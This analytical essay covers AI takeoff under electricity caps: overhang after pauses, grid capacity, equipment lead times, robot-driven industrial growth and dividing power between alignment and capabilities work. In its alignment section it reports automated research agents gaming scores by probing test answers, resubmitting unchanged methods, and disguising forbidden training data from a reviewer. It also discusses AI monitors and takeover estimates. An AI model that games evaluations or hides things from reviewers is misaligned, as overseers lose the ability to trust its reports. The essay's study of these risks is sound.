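AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* reduces the disagreement to two simple models. In one, a developer returns after a pause to the path it would have been on. In the other, it resumes at its old rate and stays behind by the length of the pause. The paper's author thinks the truth is somewhere between the two, partly because developers learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ the year before. The fivefold jump in the example is smaller than this tenfold one, at about a year's normal growth in the size of the largest runs.

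There is little historical evidence that technological progress catches up after an interruption. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by rapid catch-up, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 as the Second World War diverted industry. Engines kept improving, and jet-powered cars raised the record rapidly after 1963, but it didn't quite reach the old trend.

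The article suggests that catching up is rare because governments seldom lift bans completely, talent and investors drift away, and demand for the key input falls. These reasons apply less to a power shortage, because companies would still want to expand and could keep their researchers, though chip makers might slow down if customers had nowhere to plug in new hardware. The search also covered technologies that paused while their inputs improved, whereas in a power shortage the input itself runs short. Its failure to find examples is therefore only weak evidence against an overhang after a power cap.

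Yudkowsky and Soares object that racing ahead wouldn't prevent a sudden jump. An AI that needed much of the world's compute might soon discover algorithms that needed far less. If training took much more compute than running the model, the chips that trained it could then run many copies. They also point out that Altman went on to build much more hardware, which seems inconsistent with wanting to avoid an overhang.

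### Slow arrival, methods that don't transfer, and rivals

In practice, five gigawatts would arrive gradually. If the extra power came on over two years, the company's power would grow 2.2-fold a year, the same rate as on the steady path. Its effective compute would resume its old growth rate without a jump and stay a factor of five behind.

Large sites open in stages. Where's Your Ed At's *Where are all the data centers*, a hostile but detailed survey from May 2026, says only seven of the 30 planned buildings at Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana were running when the company called it fully operational. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says delays get longer as companies build at larger scale. A legal limit could end much faster than a grid shortage if companies had already built the sites and bought the chips. AI Impacts therefore suggests that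 governments think in advance about what follows a ceiling on training compute, and perhaps raise the ceiling gradually.

Methods tuned for one scale may also fail at another. Researchers who no longer need their methods to scale might adopt easy improvements that don't. In the fourth row of the table, half of the software gain (on a log scale) disappears at the larger size, so five times the power raises effective compute only from 9 to 15 until the company adapts its methods.

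If the shortage affects only one company, its rivals will use the new methods at scale first. In the example, a rival without a shortage is ten months ahead just before the release. Automated research could make that lead matter much more. In the high-returns case from the takeoff models, a company whose compute grew fourfold a year was making software progress ten times as fast after eight months. A two-year shortage would end long after such a rival's takeoff had begun.

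The capped company could narrow the gap by copying. Chinese developers, who are short of chips because of export controls, have done some copying, but Second Thoughts estimates that they are about eight months behind the American leaders and may be falling further behind. If the controls ended suddenly, the speed at which they caught up would be the closest thing yet to a test of algorithmic overhang.

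## Whether advanced AI could build its own power supply quickly

A company with capped power and capable AI would probably use some of that AI to get more electricity. This takes cognitive work, such as planning, design and negotiation, and physical work, such as casting turbine parts and laying cable. AI in a data centre can take over the cognitive work immediately, but it can speed up the physical work only by directing people better or by controlling existing machines.

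### Getting more from the existing grid

Utilities size a grid for its few busiest hours, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. A data centre that cuts its demand in those hours can connect without a new power station. The 76-gigawatt estimate that Ostrovsky cites rests on this idea. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) tests it with an hour-by-hour model of 16 US regions. The model keeps power stations and batteries at 2024 levels and puts new data centres wherever the grid can best take them.

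| New load | Share of its energy lost to cuts | Hours a year with cuts (average) | Regions where it must drop by over 90% at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 GW | none | 0 | none |
| 25 GW | under 0.1% | 2 | 7 of 16 |
| 50 GW | under 0.1% | 16 | 14 of 16 |
| 100 GW | 0.5% | 146 | 15 of 16 |
| 150 GW | 1.5% | 459 | 15 of 16 |

The first 10 gigawatts need no cuts, mostly because operators in California, Texas and the southern Mountain states can shift when existing batteries discharge. AI is well suited to this forecasting and scheduling problem.

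Beyond that, data centres have to be able to switch off almost completely. Software can cut only part of their power use while work continues. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, tested a controller on a 130-kilowatt cluster of 96 GPUs in London. It cut power by about 30% within 40 seconds, and held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours by slowing or delaying low-priority jobs. Most of the team works for Emerald AI, which makes the controller. The cluster already had a power connection, so the trial doesn't show how much sooner a new site could connect.

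Johnson and colleagues treat near-total power cuts as a serious burden, which they are for a company with customers. But a company that mainly runs AI researchers could pause them during a cut. At 50 gigawatts, the lost energy adds up to less than nine hours of full operation a year, and training runs can resume from saved copies.

Location is a bigger problem. Developers have announced about 13 gigawatts of new demand by 2030 in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, but in the model less than 4 gigawatts goes there. Without new capacity, data centres there would face cuts in more than 550 hours a year. Johnson and colleagues also call their results upper bounds. In September 2026 Google, NVIDIA, Emerald AI and others launched the AI Energy Management Alliance, which wants faster grid connections for data centres that commit to verifiable cuts. It says flexible operation could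 fit roughly 100 gigawatts onto the US grid, about twice what Johnson and colleagues think practical.

### Studies, design and permits

Before a large site connects to the grid, the utility has to simulate its effects, and engineers have to design the connection and apply for permits. Most of this is cognitive work, so AI could probably do the simulations, drawings and applications in days, though the utility would still have to trust the results.

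Notice periods, hearings and lawsuits would still take as long as the law allows. According to *Key Takeaways* (2026), from Duke University's Nicholas Institute, utility planning is too slow for the new demand, and federal regulators are still considering rules for connecting large sites. AI might reduce two years of studies and approvals to a few months if officials cooperated, but it would save very little time if they didn't, as with the New Mexico pipeline.

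### Turbines, transformers and solar panels

A company that needs new generating capacity has to wait for equipment. By July 2026, GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, was taking reservations for 2031 (Utility Dive's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). Fifteen months earlier, customers ordering a turbine could expect it in 2028 (Energy Connects' *Booming Power Demand Means Longer Wait for GE Vernova Customers*, 2025). Its competitor Siemens Energy has no free slots until its 2028 financial year, and S&P Global reports that slots for 2029 and 2030 are filling quickly.

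GE Vernova expects to have at least 130 gigawatts of gas turbines under contract by the end of 2026 (dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger*). Its output is 20 gigawatts a year and is due to rise to 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030 (Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW*, 2026). If output rises smoothly between those dates, a customer at the back of the queue at the end of 2026 would get a turbine in late 2031.

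Past crash programmes can help us estimate how much a new one could shorten this. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, compares how fast production grew before and after sudden jumps in demand. In the Second World War, growth in US fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier value.

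GE Vernova's plans imply growth of about 1.1-fold a year, so a similar surge would mean growth of 1.55- to 2.4-fold a year. If the surge began in January 2027, the company would clear its queue between autumn 2028 and autumn 2029. AI could help by planning production lines and catching defects, but GE Vernova has been expanding by installing hundreds of new machines in its factories, and those machines also have to be manufactured.

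An AI company could also buy another customer's place in the turbine queue. Ten gigawatts is only half a year of GE Vernova's output. The company would get its power much sooner, but the total number of turbines would not increase.

Transformers, which raise or lower voltage, are just as hard to get. Power Magazine reports average waits in mid-2025 of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* reports that the shortage is delaying projects and causing cancellations. Energy Storage Wire's *Eighty Weeks for a Transformer* claims that the machines used to make transformers take two to four years to obtain. The site is anonymous and its claim is weak evidence, but if it is right, AI could do little to ease the shortage for the first few years.

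Solar power avoids the wait for turbines. Panels in a sunny place average about a quarter of their rated output, so supplying 10 gigawatts around the clock needs roughly 40 gigawatts of panels. Covering 16 hours without much sun would take 160 gigawatt-hours of batteries, with no reserve for cloudy weeks. That is only 8% of the roughly 2,000 gigawatt-hours the world makes each year, by Denain and Rivière's count. The panels would cover around 800 square kilometres, so finding and preparing the land is probably harder than buying the parts.

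### A worked example: 10 gigawatts

Suppose a group of companies wants 10 gigawatts for new data centres, about a third of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. They choose sites where the grid can already supply the power, so nobody has to build a power station. The table uses the average transformer wait of 128 weeks, and the other times are illustrative.

| Step | Today | AI does the cognitive work | AI also halves the physical work |
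| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid studies and approval | 24 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Transformer delivery, with design and building work alongside | 30 months | 30 months | 15 months |
| Installation and testing | 3 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Total | 57 months | 36 months | about 20 months |

Automating all the cognitive work saves 21 months, but the companies could save even more without AI by ordering transformers on the first day, before approval. The whole project would then take 33 months at today's speeds, though they would risk having transformers they couldn't use. With AI, early orders and physical work done in half the time, it would take about 17 months.

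xAI's 140-megawatt site was much quicker, but 10 gigawatts would take about 71 like it at once, and there aren't enough spare gas turbines. The companies would also need around three million Rubin GPUs to use the power.

### Robots that build robots

The routes so far assume that people do the physical work. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask what happens when they no longer have to. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, describe three stages:

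1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers. With today's physical technology and AI doing all the cognitive work, the robots and factories could make a complete copy of themselves about once a year.
3. Nanotechnology builds things with tiny machines, and the doubling time gets shorter still. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for doubling every week.

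If "a few years" means three, the first stage alone would multiply output by about 2.2 each year. Wartime factories have increased output of single products that fast, but with whole economies backing them.

A shortage of workers currently limits physical growth. A second factory is no use without people to staff it, so rich countries consume most of what they make. If machines could also make workers, an economy could put nearly all its output into expansion, and growth could feed on itself.

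In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and John von Neumann's method for finding an economy's maximum growth rate. If the economy reinvested everything, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. If it reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.

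Electricity would take longer, because generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital. In Binder's simulation of the transition, generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. The US has about 1,240 gigawatts of capacity, so the first doubling would add an average of 310 gigawatts a year. If AI got a tenth of the capacity added in that doubling, it would have about four times all the AI capacity in the world at the end of 2025. A power shortage for AI could therefore ease long before total generation doubled.

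Advanced AI would have to start with very few robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The world's supply of precision reducers, the gears between a robot's motors and joints, would also limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and possibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that human engineers run the expansion, so AI might increase production faster.

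Three million robots running around the clock would work as many hours as about 12 million people on 40-hour weeks. That is enough to transform construction, but not until about three years after the surge began.

### Objections to fast physical growth

Binder doesn't expect raw materials to stop growth. Mining is only about 1% of output, so much more expensive minerals would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

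A shortage of materials or parts can still be missing from his tables. They record each industry's purchases in dollars and by broad category, so they don't list a scarce component such as a reducer or a large transformer separately. Factories can expand, so such a shortage might last only a few years, but it would fall in the years that matter for takeoff.

Binder also replies to the objection that some tasks will resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that workers can move easily between jobs, but an electrician who certifies high-voltage equipment, for example, needs training and often a licence.

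Local opposition and the law could cause longer delays. dpa-AFX reports that some places have already halted construction of new data centres. Binder thinks that if one state banned the robots, a neighbouring state would take the business, and that slow adoption would "at worst" delay an industrial explosion. He may be right over a few decades, but an industrial explosion that came three years late would not help a company whose software takeoff lasted one year. Under a legal cap, faster construction would help only in other countries.

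Slow experiments matter less for the one-year doubling time, because Binder assumes no new technology. They matter a lot for the third stage, because nobody has built general-purpose nanotechnology and AI would have to develop it through physical tests that it couldn't run as fast as it thinks.

### How far energy could grow

Forethought estimates that AI's electricity use could grow by about five orders of magnitude on Earth. When it made the estimate in 2025, AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and it supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold, to 10–30%. Solar power could increase the energy that people capture about 3,000-fold, which would bring the total increase to a factor of 300,000. Solar panels in space that captured all the sun's energy output would add another nine orders of magnitude.

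The hundredfold figure is already out of date. Thirty gigawatts of AI capacity running nonstop would use almost 1% of the world's electricity, which leaves room for a 10- to 35-fold increase in its share. The solar figure is a physical ceiling that no economy is likely to approach. The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and 3,000 times that is more than half of all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface.

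Even so, reaching the limit would take a 300,000-fold increase, which is about 18 doublings, or 18 years at one doubling a year. Reaching the limit in space would take about 30 more doublings.

### Whether software or power would come first

The table compares these times with the software examples from earlier sections. All times run from the day AI can do all the research, and any surge in manufacturing is assumed to begin that same day.

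| Event | Months |
| --- | --- |
| Software progress is ten times as fast, if the first doubling takes one month | under 4 |
| Software progress is ten times as fast, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months | 17 |
| 10 GW of new power, with AI and halved physical work | 17–20 |
| GE Vernova clears its queue after a wartime-style surge | 21–33 |
| Software progress is ten times as fast, with a new model only every three months | 27 |
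| Robot factories make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year | 36 |
| Electricity generation doubles | 48 |

A fast software loop would end before AI could add much power. A slower one would still be running when the first 10 gigawatts arrived, and the added power would speed it up. Companies could also order equipment before AI takes over research, and some of the power from it would arrive in time regardless of what AI does.

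Greenblatt and Mallen reach a similar conclusion about chips, whose factories also take a long time to build. If AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040, they estimate a 75% chance that developers could build AI that could plausibly take over without first using AI to expand chip production more than tenfold. They think there is a 60% chance that developers would actually do it this way. These are personal judgements that they said they might change on reflection.

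If the returns to software research are too low, rapid AI progress would have to wait for more power. Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to agree is Trammell's point that research teams can duplicate one another's work. If the software loop stalled, rapid progress could still come a few years later, once robots had made electricity plentiful.

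## Dividing a fixed power budget between alignment and capabilities research

Adding ten gigawatts of power would take about a year and a half even with AI's help, so a company under a cap would have a fixed supply to divide for most of a fast takeoff. *Capabilities* research makes AI systems more able or cheaper to run. *Alignment* research tries to make them reliably act as people intend. AI agents can now do some of both, and under a cap the two kinds of research would compete for the same electricity.

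### What automated alignment researchers have done

In Anthropic's weak-to-strong trial, agents looked for ways to train a strong model when only a weaker model can label its training examples. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used open models with about 0.5 billion parameters for the weak model and 4 billion for the strong one. The models judged which of two chat replies was better. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

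Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days and shared their findings on a forum. On this scale, the agents scored 0.97 and the people, who had tuned four published methods, scored 0.23. The $18,000 cost covered both the agents and the models they trained. The agents did better when each started in a different direction, because otherwise they converged on a few similar ideas.

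The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways the team had not predicted. For example, they changed their answer to one test question at a time and watched the score to find the correct answer.

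Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known failures to fix, including deception, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method had about 30 minutes to train an open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters on one H200 GPU. The score combined three to five public benchmarks, and the system rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

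The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

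In another test, closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to fix all ten failures in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same automated audit that produced both figures.

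All this took very little compute. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, which took about 800 GPU-hours to train at half an hour each. At 700 watts per GPU, with 40% of the site's power reaching the GPUs, that is 1.4 megawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt site uses in five seconds. Running the agents cost about $4 an hour each, or at most $9,600 for the ten main runs. If all of that money went toward the cost of chips, it would pay for about half a minute of a gigawatt of Rubin GPUs.

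### What the power has to cover

Alignment research needs a noticeable share of a gigawatt only if companies run far more of these agents or give them much larger experiments. A company without a power cap could buy more chips for this, but a capped company has to take the power from capabilities research, its customers or the oversight of its running agents.

Taking power from customers reduces the revenue that pays for newer chips, but doesn't slow research straight away. Taking it from oversight is riskier. Chen and colleagues used one AI monitor to check each method's code before it ran, another to compare the code with the agent's written description, and a third to scan the agents' full transcripts afterwards. If monitors like these used a tenth as much compute as the agents they watched, a company with 500 megawatts of AI researchers would need 50 megawatts for oversight. Moving that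 power to research would allow 10% more researchers, but people might not notice the harm until something went wrong.

### The cost of giving alignment a fifth

The earlier takeoff models give a rough estimate of how much software progress slows when power is taken from capabilities research. In the fitted case, the pace of software progress is proportional to (experiment compute)^(2/3) × (AI labour)^(1/3).

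| What alignment takes | Remaining pace | Capabilities research slows by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of AI labour | 0.8^(1/3) = 0.93 | 7% |
| 20% of experiment compute | 0.8^(2/3) = 0.86 | 14% |
| 20% of both | 0.8 | 20% |
| 20% of both, high-returns case (λ = 1.5) | 0.8^1.5 = 0.72 | 28% |

The 7% slowdown comes from moving a fifth of the AI labour to alignment, which is only a tenth of the research power if labour and experiments each use half. To give alignment a fifth of the research power through labour alone, the company would have to move 40% of its AI researchers, which would slow capabilities research by 16%. Alignment would also have no compute for experiments, and in this formula a team with no experiments makes no progress.

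In the fitted case, software progress eventually returns to the rate that compute growth allows, so diverting resources to alignment delays progress without permanently slowing it. If alignment permanently takes a fifth of both inputs, the company's software ends up about 27% behind where it would have been, a delay of about eight months at the capped pace of 1.6-fold a year. If alignment takes a fifth of the labour alone, the delay is less than three months.

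In the high-returns case, giving alignment a fifth of both inputs makes capabilities progress take 1.4 times as long. With compute fixed, progress reaches a tenfold pace after about 41 months instead of 29, or after nine months instead of six and a half if software is already doubling every month.

A company that now gives alignment 5% of its research power could quadruple that amount by raising the share to 20%, while capabilities research would lose only 16% of its power. This looks very good if alignment progress is proportional to power. If progress instead grows as power raised to an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling the power would only double progress, and with an exponent of 0.2 it would add about a third. Nobody has measured this exponent for alignment research.

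### Small experiments and frontier models

Half-hour runs on one GPU suggest that alignment research may not need large experiments. If so, a company could give alignment many AI researchers and little experiment compute, which would take less away from capabilities research. Chen and colleagues also had agents work for a week each on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, tackling all ten failures at once. These models are still far smaller than a frontier model.

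The production test in the weak-to-strong trial suggests the opposite. Wen and colleagues warn that ideas found on small models may not carry over to large ones, and that some approaches fail on small models only because those models aren't capable enough. An agent that tested only small models would discard those approaches. Capabilities research has the same problem with scale-dependent algorithms.

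Chen and colleagues also expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, and to need many long runs to measure reliably. If one test takes two days instead of half an hour, the same GPUs can try about a hundredth as many methods. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. A fixed 20% could therefore be plenty at the start of a takeoff but too little later.

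### Checking the results

Capabilities researchers can usually tell whether a change made a model faster or better at a test, but alignment researchers want to know how a model will behave in situations they haven't thought of. Chen and colleagues chose failures that have public benchmarks partly because Aleksandr Bowkis and others argued that automated research is dangerous where people have to judge it and can miss its errors.

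The agents' own behaviour supports the worry. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 2.4% of cases. Most of it was crude, such as resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, but some agents tried to disguise forbidden training data from the reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about agents that try harder.

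Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. People do most of that design work for now, and extra power doesn't give them more hours. Once AI researchers produced methods faster than people could design tests for them, adding more AI researchers would help little. The human limit in Tadepalli's model similarly holds back a workforce that can do only some of the tasks. AI could help write the tests, but someone would have to check those too.

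Unknown failures are also part of the problem. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. An agent can't fix a failure that nobody has a test for, so the 65% and 72% above aren't shares of everything that might go wrong.

### Work that serves both aims

The arithmetic counts all power spent on alignment as lost to capabilities, which is only partly true. An agent that fakes its results is both unsafe and less useful for research, so a company would spend power on reducing reward hacking even if it cared only about speed. Weak-to-strong methods could also help developers train models on tasks where good labels are scarce. Where the two aims overlap, giving alignment 20% of the power slows capabilities research by less than a 20% power cut would.

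The overlap also means a company could meet a promised 20% share without moving any GPUs, by counting its ordinary post-training as alignment. The agents can do either kind of research too. The system that Chen and colleagues built to raise safety scores, for example, could raise capability scores if someone changed the benchmarks.

### Whether a cap helps safety

The best argument that a power cap helps alignment is that it gives people more time. In the fitted case, software quality doubles about every four months without a cap and about every 18 months with one, so people who design evaluations, check results and write rules would have roughly four times as long for each doubling. Automated alignment research would slow as well, but if it really needs little compute, it would slow less than capabilities research.

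The benefit is much smaller when returns to software research are high, because the cap then delays a tenfold pace by only about nine months. The benefit may also be temporary, since extra power at the end of a shortage could increase effective compute severalfold. A cap on one company also gives its rivals the lead, whatever they spend on alignment.

A cap could also make progress harder to see. Outsiders can count data centres and estimate their power use, but they can't see a better training method. In the worked example in the feedback loop chapter, software becomes 360 times as good in 17 months on the same chips, and a regulator who watched only electricity would see no change. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside knowing, and that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies for research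 or don't specify what to report. The cap probably wouldn't push companies much further toward software, because they already look for software gains as hard as they can, but it would take away the hardware growth that outsiders can follow.

Anthropic wants alignment and security to mature faster than capabilities advance, and gives this as one reason for supporting coordinated, verifiable limits on the pace of AI development. A power cap is a blunt way to achieve this. It slows whichever kind of research uses more compute, and leaves each company to decide how to divide its remaining power between the two.

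### What companies have promised

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for alignment research. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would give the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Six sources told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team's budget never came close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. One source said nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The team published one paper on weak-to-strong supervision, but the source said the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike,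 had resigned. According to a later *New Yorker* report relayed by Tech Brew, the team got around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. Leike has since co-authored Anthropic's weak-to-strong trial.

In August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the commitment as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company" (Windows Central, *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*, 2024). This much broader purpose could include testing and monitoring commercial products. Later that month, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left.

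Even if OpenAI had kept the original promise, the promised compute would soon have been a small share of its total. The company's compute spending was growing about 3.7-fold a year, so a fifth of its mid-2023 compute would have been about 5% of the total a year later and 1.5% after two years. Under a power cap, where compute grows at most 40% a year, it would still be about 10% after two years. A promise like this therefore stays significant for longer under a cap, but keeping it also leaves a smaller share of the company's compute for other work.

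More recent disclosures mostly give headcounts or spending. Anthropic said on 31 August 2026 that it was moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security (ITPro, *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*). In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson roughly estimated staffing and called the investment in safety roles a "rounding error" next to what companies spend on making AI more powerful. Headcounts will become a worse guide as agents do more of the work.

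Outside researchers have far less to spend. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The fund then totaled about $34 million, enough to pay for a gigawatt of Rubin GPUs for about 30 hours, and its typical grants were £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI said that frontier developers were uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs large-scale compute, which makes their own allocation decisions more important.

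Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could support alignment and safety research if companies lack the incentive to do enough of it. The support could include compute allocations, tax incentives, prizes and advance commitments to buy results. They don't say how large a compute allocation should be or who would supply it. Under a power cap, a government could reserve part of any new grid capacity for safety research, or let a company exceed its limit only for that purpose. Either rule would need a way to tell alignment work from capabilities work, which the spending reports that Chan and colleagues want from companies wouldn't provide.
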